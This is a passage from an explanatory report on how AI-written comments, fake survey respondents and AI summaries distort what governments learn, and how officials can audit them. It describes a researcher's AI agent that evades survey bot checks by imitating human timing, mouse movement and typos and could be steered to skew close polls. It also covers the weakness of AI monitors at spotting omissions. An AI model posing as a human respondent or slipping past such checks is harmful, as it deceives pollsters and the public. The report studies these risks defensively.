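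American agencies have some protection against mass comments because the law does not require them to consider how many they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal employees who handled public comments, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the substance of each distinct argument. An agency can therefore treat 20,000 emails making one point as one point. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by issue and flag near-duplicates from a single source. But neither approach shows a minister how many people object or which facts are invented. A model can write "my business would close" on behalf of a business that does not exist.

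### What AI-written comments leave out

Even if real people send the comments, a model may change what officials can learn from them. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They asked five AI models how 558 sets of proposed regulations should change, then compared the answers with what real commenters had said. One AI model split the answers and the real comments into separate claims, and another judged which claims matched. When people checked 52 of these judgements without seeing the model's verdicts, they agreed with 87 percent.

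The AI-written comments sounded like real ones but usually made different points. Between 65 and 82 percent of the models' stylistic features and ways of framing an argument matched those of real commenters, compared with only 18 to 30 percent of their claims. The table compares the claims of one model, GPT-5 mini, with those of people.

| Share of claims that... | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
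| make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| appeal to values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| ask for changes to the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The models' comments were also spread too evenly. They covered 78 to 99 percent of the provisions in a proposal, while people's comments covered 46 percent and concentrated on a few. An official can learn much more from 300 people complaining about the same clause than from comments that each work through every clause.

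If half the claims an agency received came from people and half from a model like this one, procedural arguments would rise from 15.7 percent of the total to 38 percent, and outright opposition would fall from about 30 percent to 18 percent. Officials might conclude that the public had become less hostile and more interested in procedure, although nobody had changed their mind. Even a perfect AI summary of these comments would give them the same impression.

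This is close to the worst case, because the models were given no commenter's story. Someone who types only "object to this rule for me" might get similar results, but someone who first describes their own flooded shop should get a comment about the shop. Spangher and colleagues found some evidence that adding information helps. When they gave GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a real one rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. They conclude that "the missing ingredient is information, not instruction". GPT-5 was the strongest model they tested, and newer ones may do better.

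### AI agents in opinion polls

A government that can't trust the number of letters it receives could commission a poll. Pollsters choose whom to ask, so a campaign can't sway the result simply by sending more messages. But many online polls recruit volunteers whom the pollster never meets, and an AI agent can pose as one.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini. A program gave it an invented identity, including an age, income, education and home state, and a record of its previous answers. It spent a realistic amount of time reading each question, moved the mouse like a person and made typing mistakes. In 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch bots and careless people, it made ten errors. It declined 97.7 percent of the questions that set tasks easy for AI but hard for most people,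 such as writing code in the old programming language Fortran.

A few fake respondents can change the result of a close poll. If 800 people favour one candidate and 784 favour the other, 17 fake supporters are enough to put the second candidate ahead. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each. Pollsters often adjust their results if a sample contains too many supporters of one party, but this would not have exposed the agent. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, it still reported the party affiliation it had been assigned, while 97.3 percent of its answers backed the Republican candidate for 2028, up from 38.3 percent.

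Passing one survey is easier than staying undetected in a panel, a group of people whom a company surveys repeatedly. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that better panels track members' identities, devices and behaviour over time, and that Westwood did not test his agent against these checks. They also object that other researchers cannot reproduce his results because he withheld his code. One member of the team works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it.

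Prolific also funded a study that looked for AI agents in real surveys. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older kinds of bots, since chatbots given the same survey did better than people on most measures. Prolific's detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but those tests covered only five AI systems, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot examine the detector. The study suggests that AI agents were still rare on most platforms at the time, but its lead author, Andrew Gordon, says he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

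Real respondents may also let AI answer for them. *Who Answered This Survey?* separates these people from invented ones because the two need different solutions. An identity check will stop an invented person, but not a real one who hands the survey to a chatbot. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3 percent of a sample from Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that, in simulations, AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than people's, especially about social groups. A ruler reading such answers might see less hostility between groups than exists.

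### Asking a model instead of the public

Some researchers use AI respondents on purpose. They ask a model to answer as a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio, then as a retired farmer from Texas, and so on until they have a sample. These synthetic respondents are cheap, and researchers can ask them as many questions as they like. A government that relied on them alone would be consulting a model of the public instead of the public itself.

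A ruler cannot learn from such a model anything that is missing from both its training data and its instructions. Suppose two towns have the same mix of ages, incomes and jobs, but the water in one turned brown last week. If the ministry describes the towns to the model only by age, income and job, it will get the same range of answers for both. It could ask 10,000 synthetic residents instead of 100 and still not learn about the water. In control theory terms, the ministry has stopped measuring the real system and is running a simulation that may have drifted from it.

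Spangher and colleagues also tested synthetic commenters by having each model answer seven times, each time as a different kind of commenter, such as a company or a labour union. GPT-5's combined answers contained 60.4 percent of the claims real commenters had made, up from 37.8 percent, but mostly because it wrote more claims. Only about 20 percent of its claims matched a real one, and an official reading them would not know which. The claims might still help the official spot objections before a consultation opens.

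Telling a model whom to represent changed its position more than its arguments. When asked to write as a labour union, models still argued mainly about procedure and economics. Across the experiment, about three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. Spangher and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success getting models to answer survey questions as a particular group would. They suspect that the formal language of regulations leads models to write like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this.

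Westwood did not design the agent to reproduce national opinion, but its answers show what could go wrong if a ruler used it for that. It said it owned its home 94.3 percent of the time when its assigned age was over 65 and never when it was under 30, although plenty of real Americans under 30 own homes. Whatever its assigned identity, it also refused to agree with two statements from a questionnaire that measures people's appetite for chaos. Westwood could fix this by editing the instructions, but then a ruler's estimate of how many people would welcome disorder would depend on the edit.

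### People who could not write the letter before

Even before the public wrote with AI, governments did not hear from everyone. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations about AI policy that drew 510 responses in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Academics sent 42 of the Colombian responses, and only one was classed as coming from an individual. The effort of responding had kept out nearly everyone except people used to writing to governments.

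AI can lower that barrier. The Guardian's report on the flood of letters, which InternetUA translated into Ukrainian, also describes chatbots as giving ordinary people free, if sometimes unreliable, legal and administrative help. A care worker who speaks little English could explain in Tagalog that her employer doesn't pay her for travelling between clients, and a chatbot could turn this into a clear complaint that cites the right law. She might never have written without help, so her letter would give officials new information about unpaid travel, even though a model generated every word.

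The form of a comment can also affect whether an agency answers it. Spangher and colleagues found that law firms focus on legal arguments and industry on economic ones, the two kinds that agencies are most obliged to address. Individuals spread their comments over many subjects, which makes them harder to answer. A model could help the care worker write like a law firm, but it might drop the detail about her Sunday bus journeys, which the official could not have guessed. An agency could avoid this loss by inviting people to attach their own notes or a voice recording, in any language, with the polished version.

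So officials may receive letters from more people while learning less from each one. A regulator cannot tell from a rise in complaints which effect is larger, because the extra complaints might come from people like the care worker or from people who already complained often. To find out, it would have to ask some of the complainants whether they had complained before.

### Channels that are harder to fake

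Polls that begin with a random list of addresses are much safer than polls open to volunteers. The pollster writes to selected households, so a campaign cannot create accounts and wait for an invitation. Westwood thinks such polls are probably immune to his attack. They cost more than open online polls because many households ignore the letter. People who do reply may still ask a chatbot what to say.

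Panels with verified members also make fraud harder, since each fake person needs a convincing identity and history. They wouldn't stop all fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money, some of whom buy other workers' account numbers. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

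An interviewer who meets people face to face can see that they exist and ask about details a chatbot would not know. But if each interview takes three hours, including travel, 1,000 interviews would take one person nearly two years of work. The four in-person roundtables in Australia's consultation reached 59 people in total. Gordon warns against going back to in-person interviews alone, because their samples are typically less diverse than online ones.

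Physical measurements do not depend on what people write. Southern California's air agency could measure the pollution from gas heaters, and fake comments would not change the result. But an instrument could not show whether a family could afford to replace its heater, so somebody would still have to ask them.

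## How can officials audit a picture of society that a model has made?

Sending somebody to ask families whether they can afford a new heater is about the most expensive check a government can make. Many checks cost far less because they only compare a model's summary with the raw record. An official who spends an afternoon checking a summary of 100,000 consultation responses against the originals can learn a good deal about how far to trust it, though false statements are much easier to find than omissions.

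### Following a statement back to its source

The easiest check is to follow a statement in a briefing back to the passages behind it, but this is quick only if the system has traceability, meaning that each statement links to its sources. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a system built around this property in *Traceable by Design*. They applied it to the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on matters such as addictive app design and exploitative subscriptions. The consultation drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025. Most people filled in a short web form, but some organisations attached long position papers.

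The system first turns the attachments into text and splits them into paragraphs. It scores each paragraph with a formula that adds points for length and the share of letters and subtracts points for digits, then skips those that score too low. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, reads each remaining paragraph or web response separately and names its topics. It can use seven topics that match the plans for the law or add a new one. For every topic, it must copy at least one supporting passage word for word. This produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotes.

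The researchers then used ordinary text-matching software to look for each quote in its source paragraph. The software found 99.1 percent of them, allowing for small differences, and the model may have invented the other 190 or so. A ministry could run this check on every quote for almost nothing. Because the software only compares strings of characters, it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

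The model generated 1,458 new labels, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers merged into 224. The new labels covered concerns that the seven original topics would have missed, such as censorship by payment companies and the ownership of digital goods. A public dashboard shows the labels before and after merging, so an analyst can look for concerns that were lost, as some were in the Scottish trial of Consult.

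Japanese developers have built open tools for the same purpose, which they call "broad listening". *public information AI* (Nishio, 2025) introduces one of them, Kouchou AI, which came out of the Digital Democracy 2030 project. Its developers drew on Talk to the City, an earlier program that groups similar comments and lets readers open a group to see the comments inside. Local government staff can upload a spreadsheet of comments without knowing how to program. Since the code is public, a critic with the same comments can rerun the analysis with different settings and see whether the groups change. One function picks out dense clusters, where many people say similar things, so anyone who relied on it alone would miss comments that resemble no others.

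Links in both systems start from something in the summary, so an official can't use them to look up what it left out. If 40 people warn that a new rule would shut out blind customers and the model gives their warning no label, the official has nothing to click on, even if every quote on the dashboard is genuine. A genuine quote can also mislead. Bertaglia and colleagues told the model to copy the smallest passage that clearly supported the topic, which might keep "I support the ban" and drop "if small shops are exempt". An official would have to open the full paragraph to see the condition.

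The system does make omissions easier to look for, because it records which paragraphs it skipped. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that the scoring formula works badly on tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements, so an auditor could start with those. The dashboard also contains 137 submissions with no topic, which one person could read in about an hour. But the model returned nothing for a third of the passages it did read. Many of these were probably signatures and headings, which it was instructed to ignore, but the researchers have not yet evaluated the quality of its topics, so nobody knows how many real concerns it missed.

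### Reading a random sample

An official can estimate how often the model gets things wrong by checking a random sample of its labels. If the official checks 300 labels and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

Checking a random sample of about 300 responses would take about two hours at 23 seconds each, the median in the Scottish trial. Checking all 100,000 would take about 640 hours, or four months of one person's working time. The sample does not have to grow with the number of responses, and the same is true of the Home Office's checks of asylum summaries.

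To find omissions, the official has to sample the raw record instead and look for each response's content in the summary. If 0.5 percent of respondents hold a view, the chance of finding it at least once in n responses is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 78 percent for 300 responses and 95 percent for about 600. The table shows how many responses an official would have to read for more common and rarer views.

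| Share of respondents who hold the view | Responses to read for a 95% chance of meeting it | Time at 23 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 23 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 4 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 19 hours |

These figures hold only if officials notice the omitted view whenever they read a response that contains it. In a test mentioned earlier, clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even with the source document beside them. If officials did no better, they would need to read about 1,200 responses to have a 95 percent chance of catching a missing view that 0.5 percent of people held. Random reading is also unlikely to catch very rare warnings. If five people out of 100,000 give a warning, a sample of 600 has only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

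The official has to draw the sample from the original record, before any software has filtered it. A sample taken from the paragraphs that Bertaglia and colleagues' system sent to the model could never reveal a mistake in the scoring formula. People should also label the sample without seeing the model's answers. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education research, cites a study in which people were less accurate when they first saw a wrong label from a model, because they tended to adopt it.

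### Correcting the totals

Human labels from a random sample can also correct the model's totals. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works even if the model is consistently wrong in one direction, as long as the sample is random and the labels are right.

Suppose a model reads 100,000 responses and reports that 30 percent support a proposal. People label a random sample of 500 by hand and find that the model wrongly counted 8 percent of the sample as support and missed support in another 2 percent. The corrected figure is therefore 30 − 8 + 2 = 24 percent.

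*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this correction is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, and gives a formula for its uncertainty. With 100,000 responses, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 labels. The variance is about (0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²)/500, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of 2.7 points. With the 500 labels alone, the variance is (0.24 × 0.76)/500 and the margin is 3.7 points. An official who ignored the labels and trusted the model would calculate a margin of only 0.3 points around a figure that was 6 points too high.

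If the model makes enough mistakes, this simple correction can be less precise than the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a more general version that multiplies the model's answers by a weight, λ. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. Any fixed weight leaves the result unbiased, and with the best one the variance is never greater than with the labels alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the margin to 2.4 points.

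Officials can calculate in advance how many labels they need, using formulas from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). For a margin of 2 points in the example, they would need about 750 labels with the model and 1,750 without it. At 23 seconds a label, the model saves a little over six hours of work. That is useful, but a ministry that wants only one national figure could get a good estimate without any model.

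How far a model reduces the number of visits officials need depends on how unpredictable its errors are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the uncertainty in the labelled sample comes from variation in the gap between people's answers and the model's. If a model overestimates hardship by almost exactly ten points in every district, a few visits will reveal the error. If it is ten points too high in some districts and ten too low in others, its average may look right, but officials will need many more visits to be sure.

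Correcting a national total does not correct the figures for each group. If small businesses sent 5 percent of the responses, only about 25 of the 500 responses that people labelled will be theirs. Even if the model makes the same mistakes with them as with everyone else, the margin of error for their corrected figure is about 12 points. The method also can't correct the count for a concern that isn't on the list of themes, because neither the model nor the people will have labelled it.

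### Conclusions from uncorrected labels

Using a model's labels without correction can lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks from earlier research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and human labels. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

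A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they showed a statistically significant difference where people's labels showed none, or if they missed or reversed one that people's labels showed. This happened about 31 percent of the time with the best models and 50 percent with the smallest. GPT-4o, the best of them, missed 32 percent of the differences in people's labels and reversed another 4 percent. When people's labels showed no difference, its labels showed one 26 percent of the time.

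Baumann and colleagues also showed how easily a researcher could do this on purpose. By choosing among the 18 models and a few wordings of the instructions, the researcher could find a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where people's labels showed none. A department that wanted to show that rural voters liked its plan could try one prompt after another until the labels supported that claim. The minister would see only the last attempt, and every quote in it might be genuine. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and instructions in advance and report every combination they try, and ministries could do the same.

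Current models label text more accurately than GPT-4o, but accuracy may not be enough. *Benchmark Illusion* simulated three labellers reading medical notes to find out whether a drug caused side effects. One made mistakes at random and was 85 percent accurate. The other two were about 94 percent accurate, but one mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, and the other mostly missed them in patients who did not. The drug's true effect was 1.0. The random labeller produced an estimate of 0.62, while the two more accurate ones produced 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true effect. A ministry comparing regions could be misled in the same way if its model labelled complaints more accurately in one dialect than in another.

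High agreement with people doesn't rule out wrong conclusions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a test that allows a model to replace a human labeller if, on 50 to 100 examples, it matches the consensus of at least three people as well as one of them would. Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed this test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false findings was about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Correction methods similar to prediction-powered inference also kept false findings down, but they missed many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model, conclusions were wrong about 20 percent of the time, less often on average than with any method that used a model.

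This is consistent with the guarantee that a well-chosen weight never makes an estimate less precise, because the guarantee concerns the variance of a single estimate. Baumann and colleagues looked at whether the difference between two groups passed a threshold for significance, and many of the differences were close to it. A ministry can calculate the margin of error with and without the model, and leave the model out if it doesn't narrow the margin.

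### Planting responses and asking a second model

Officials can plant complaints to test whether a model favours the minister's projects, and also to find out how common a concern has to be before the minister hears about it. An official might write responses about an invented problem, such as an online form that rejects houseboat addresses, and add them to a copy of the record so that they don't affect the real totals. If the summary leaves out the problem when one response mentions it but includes it when 20 do, the threshold is roughly somewhere between those numbers. The official should repeat the test with other subjects and styles, because a system that reports a clear complaint may miss a rambling one.

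The test works only if the invented problem doesn't appear in any real response. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a similar difficulty with medical notes. To test whether AI can find omissions, the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the edited text no longer read naturally.

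They then gave AI reviewers the transcript of each consultation and two notes, one complete and one with an error. Guessing would pick out the flawed note half the time. Across eight designs, the reviewers scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained something false or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it left something out. The researchers attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the model to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had found the same weakness in a much simpler task, in which models saw an original text beside a shortened copy and had to say what was missing. Models did poorly, although simple software could have solved the problem. The paper cautions that a model that passed might still miss subtler omissions.

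Model reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete ones. If a ministry used it on 1,000 summaries, 100 of which left out something important, at these rates it would flag about 37 of those and 56 complete ones. Officials could read all 93 in a day or two and fix the 37, but they would still not know about the 63 incomplete summaries it missed.

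Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. More capable models also share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that people may rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers start to miss the same things.

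Looking inside the models doesn't solve this either. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple detectors, called probes, to judge whether a claim was true from a model's activations. In their written answers, two models accepted the same 13.3 percent of false claims, while probes on those models accepted the same 9.1 percent. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a summary is complete. When they disagree, officials at least know where to start reading, as in the study of comments on food shops.

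### Checking the record against the world

Checking the model's picture against the record will not help if bots wrote most of the record or frightened people left out what mattered. In those cases, somebody has to visit people or measure something directly.

Fieldwork can also correct the model's figures, with inspectors' findings in place of human labels. For example, a model might estimate hardship in 1,000 districts, and inspectors might visit 50 of them at random. If the gap between the model's estimate and the inspectors' finding averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8, officials can correct the national average by 10 points, with a margin of about 2.2 points either way. If hardship itself varies between districts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 50 visits alone would give a margin of about 5.5 points. The model makes the national average much more precise here,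 even though its estimates are badly wrong, because its errors vary much less than hardship does.

At a day per visit, fifty visits would take one inspector ten weeks. The inspectors should not know the model's estimates in advance, and local officials should not know which districts are on the list, or they may prepare for the visit. Fifty visits are too few to find a rare problem, and people who are afraid to complain in writing may not speak openly to a government inspector either. Visits work best for conditions that an inspector can see, such as an empty clinic or a dry well.

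### What the law could require

People outside a ministry need access to the record and the system to make these checks. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes that American law encourage agencies to make their systems open to audit. Governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, he argues, but that expertise makes it hard for courts, legislators and the public to tell how well governments are doing their job. He calls this a trap. In response, the law requires records and procedures, but these have become so elaborate that they are hard to follow too. A recent change to a single number in the air quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

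Caputo's first proposal is a Model and System Dossier, which would become part of the official record whenever an agency relied on AI for a rule or a decision. It would include the system's purpose, the data behind it, its error rates for different groups, the results of attempts to make it fail, and a log of every change. It would also list the officials responsible and whether a person reviews each output. Caputo wants agencies to track how often reviewers overrule the system and how quickly they approve its results, because a reviewer who approves a 50-page case in 30 seconds cannot have checked it.

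The second proposal covers changes to a model. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and the new one may sort the same comments into different themes, as Mistral and GPT-5.4 did. If an update significantly changed the results, the factors behind them or their effect on particular groups, Caputo would require the agency to update its dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. If the update amounted to changing a rule, the agency would have to follow the normal process for amending rules. Small updates would need only an entry in the log.

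A ministry that uses a model to summarize public consultations could keep a few old consultations as a fixed test set and run every new version of the model on them. If the share of people the model reported as worried about cost rose from 20 to 28 percent, the change would have to come from the model, because the responses were the same. Without such a test, a minister might see the same rise between two years' consultations and conclude that the public had become poorer.

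Caputo's third proposal is "deference to audit". American courts used to defer to agencies on many questions because the agencies were the experts. Caputo would have courts presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited its AI to a set standard and an independent body had confirmed this. Opponents could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. Judges can check whether a model was tested even though they may be unable to tell whether it is accurate. If a supplier claimed that its model was a trade secret, the court could let the other side's experts examine it in confidence.

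An audit's value depends largely on who writes the standard. If the standard resembled the Home Office's marking scheme for asylum summaries, an agency could pass its audit and win the court's deference with a system that regularly left out the most important fact. A good standard would require checks for false statements, planted omissions, and blind readings of the raw record.

Relying on documents is also difficult because an agency can disclose how a system makes decisions without giving anyone the means to verify it, as Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. A regulator that demands transparency may therefore be unable to judge whether it has received any. Caputo partly anticipates this problem by proposing that an agency's own auditors do some of the work and that outside bodies check the results. One such body is the Government Accountability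 Office, which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. He accepts that these bodies would need more technical staff.

### Would overseers just depend on another model?

Caputo also hopes that AI will help overseers understand government directly. A member of Congress could ask a model which assumptions lie behind an agency's cost estimate and how changing them would affect the result. AI auditors could examine every decision an agency makes, whereas human auditors can examine only a few. He argues that most of these decisions currently receive no outside review, so even imperfect AI review would be an improvement.

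Congress would then rely on its own model to find out what the agency's model had done, which is riskier for some questions than others. If a legislator asks what value the agency placed on a human life, the model can cite the page and an aide can read it in a minute, so the legislator hardly needs to trust the model. But if the legislator asks what the agency failed to consider, there may be no page to cite. Finding omissions is the kind of review AI does worst, and checking a reply that nothing is missing would mean reading the record.

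Opponents of the agency can help find omissions, which are hard to spot but easy to prove. Once somebody has found the response about blind customers, anyone can check that the summary doesn't mention it. A trade union, a business group and a disability charity could each search the record with their own tools and bring the court whatever passages helped their case. Early modern princes used rival advisers in much the same way. The groups might all miss something if they used similar models, but each would ask different questions and have members who knew what to look for. They can do this only if the agency lets them search the raw record.

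Caputo says AI escapes the trap only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what government does. He concedes that if audit costs rise in proportion, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork. Sampling partly helps, since a larger record does not need a larger sample. But AI appeals to rulers mainly because it offers a detailed picture, and a more detailed picture takes more work to audit. Correcting one national figure takes 500 labels and about three hours. To correct the same figure just as precisely for each of 20 regions, officials would need 10,000 labels and about 64 hours, and they would need more labels for every group within those regions that they wanted to see separately.

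## Will governments keep the people, the access and the motive to check?

Sixty-four hours of labelling is a small job for a large ministry if it still employs people who can tell when a label is wrong. Those people also need the original record and, for some tests, must be free to rerun the model. A manager also has to approve nearly two weeks of an analyst's time for a check that will probably find nothing serious.

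### Skills that fade

An official who has read thousands of letters about housing knows roughly what the next pile will contain. If the summary leaves out landlords, the official will probably wonder why, because letters mentioned them in every previous year. Someone who reads only summaries gradually loses this sense of what to expect, with little warning, because an omission doesn't look like a mistake.

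The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in only 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell within months. But the study only compared two periods, so a difference in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

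Beginners may never acquire the skill. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students, also published in 2025, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that programmers who learned an unfamiliar tool with AI help scored 50 percent on a quiz about it, while those who worked without AI scored 67 percent.

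None of these people were checking government summaries, so the size of the effect on officials is unknown. Losing a skill also may not matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that it disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Its example of a loss that doesn't is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Officials can likewise safely forget how to sort letters into piles. But noticing what a summary has left out is part of seeing accurately, and AI reviewers are still poor at it.

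The blind reading that ministries need for an audit would also give analysts regular practice in this skill. Each analyst would read for two hours per consultation, enough time for about 300 responses.

### Fewer people and more systems

The American government has been losing staff while it adopts AI. *Workforce Changes*, a data page from the federal personnel office (OPM), shows that the government had 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, although some defence figures were incomplete. The congressional auditor, GAO (2026), found that 22 large agencies lost more than 11 percent of their workforce between December 2024 and January 2026. OPM's own staff fell by 35 percent, and 57 percent of those who left had at least 11 years of service, according to another GAO study reported by MeriTalk (2026).

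Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the official inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at 105 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent because it uses a higher total for 2024. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not started.

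The administration cut staff through hiring freezes, layoffs and offers of paid resignation, so the inventory doesn't show that AI replaced the people who left. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that the staff cuts and the adoption of AI should be considered together, because the government is shedding experts just as it adopts a technology that experts need to oversee. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, including one that summarises clinical data. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that the department hired six disability claims examiners between January and August 2026, compared with about 1,000 in a normal year. About 2,600 had left since January 2025. The high-impact systems may do quite different work from these examiners, but the department has almost stopped hiring examiners, so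 it is also not training the people who could check AI-assisted claims in ten years.

At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back, with few privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they use. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from damaging a computer system, but it wouldn't reveal that a report had left something out. An adviser at the American border agency argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop.

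### Knowing where the models are

An auditor who wants a random sample of AI-assisted documents first needs a list of them. Britain's Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) records that each main part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer to see that it uses AI responsibly. But without central records, the ministry would struggle to estimate how often AI-assisted documents contain mistakes.

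In October 2024 a minister said AI was helping the ministry analyse more than 8,000 responses to a review of defence strategy, 2.2 million words in all, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* (2024). At 250 words a minute, one person could read all of them in about 147 hours, or four working weeks. Having people read every response would have been manageable for a review that shapes years of defence spending.

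The American inventory gives outsiders a place to start, but it has large gaps. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use many ordinary commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. That designation also became narrower. The strictest rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome in 2024, but only AI that was its "principal basis" in 2025. Brookings found 32 systems that agencies had downgraded between the two years, including some that sort threats for the FBI. An agency could argue that a summary is never the principal basis for a decision because an official reads it and then decides, even if the official reads nothing else.

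High-impact systems are supposed to have an independent review. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside count of the official data, found that agencies reported a completed arrangement for this review for 37 of the 445 systems and one in progress for 90. They gave no answer for the other 318. Some of those may have had an unrecorded review, and some were not yet in use. But Brookings found that even among high-impact systems already in use, more than 85 percent lacked some of the required risk information.

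### What the supplier keeps

A government can buy a good system from a company and still check it, but only if the contract gives it the means to do so. According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed American systems for which agencies gave details. UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI* reports that a British defence minister said the split between public and private work on military AI was "not currently tracked".

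Suppose a fishing port complains in March that a ministry's AI summary of a September consultation ignored its response. To find out why, an official needs the exact instructions, the text the model received, its output and the model version that produced it. The first three should be in the logs. If the supplier holds the logs and deletes them after 90 days, the official can confirm that the port's response is missing from the summary but can't tell whether the model missed it or a filter removed it first. If the supplier has also retired that version, the official can't repeat the task to see whether the same thing happens.

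A government can also lose a supplier altogether. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to drop their contracts with the company and stop using its software. GovExec found Claude named in 25 uses in the inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. A supplier could also go bankrupt, raise its prices or withdraw a product. In any of these cases, an agency's tests of the old model would be of little help in judging the new one. An agency that had spent a year learning which complaints Claude tended to miss would have to start again, and it could compare the two models on the same records only if it had saved Claude's outputs.

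### What AI companies can see

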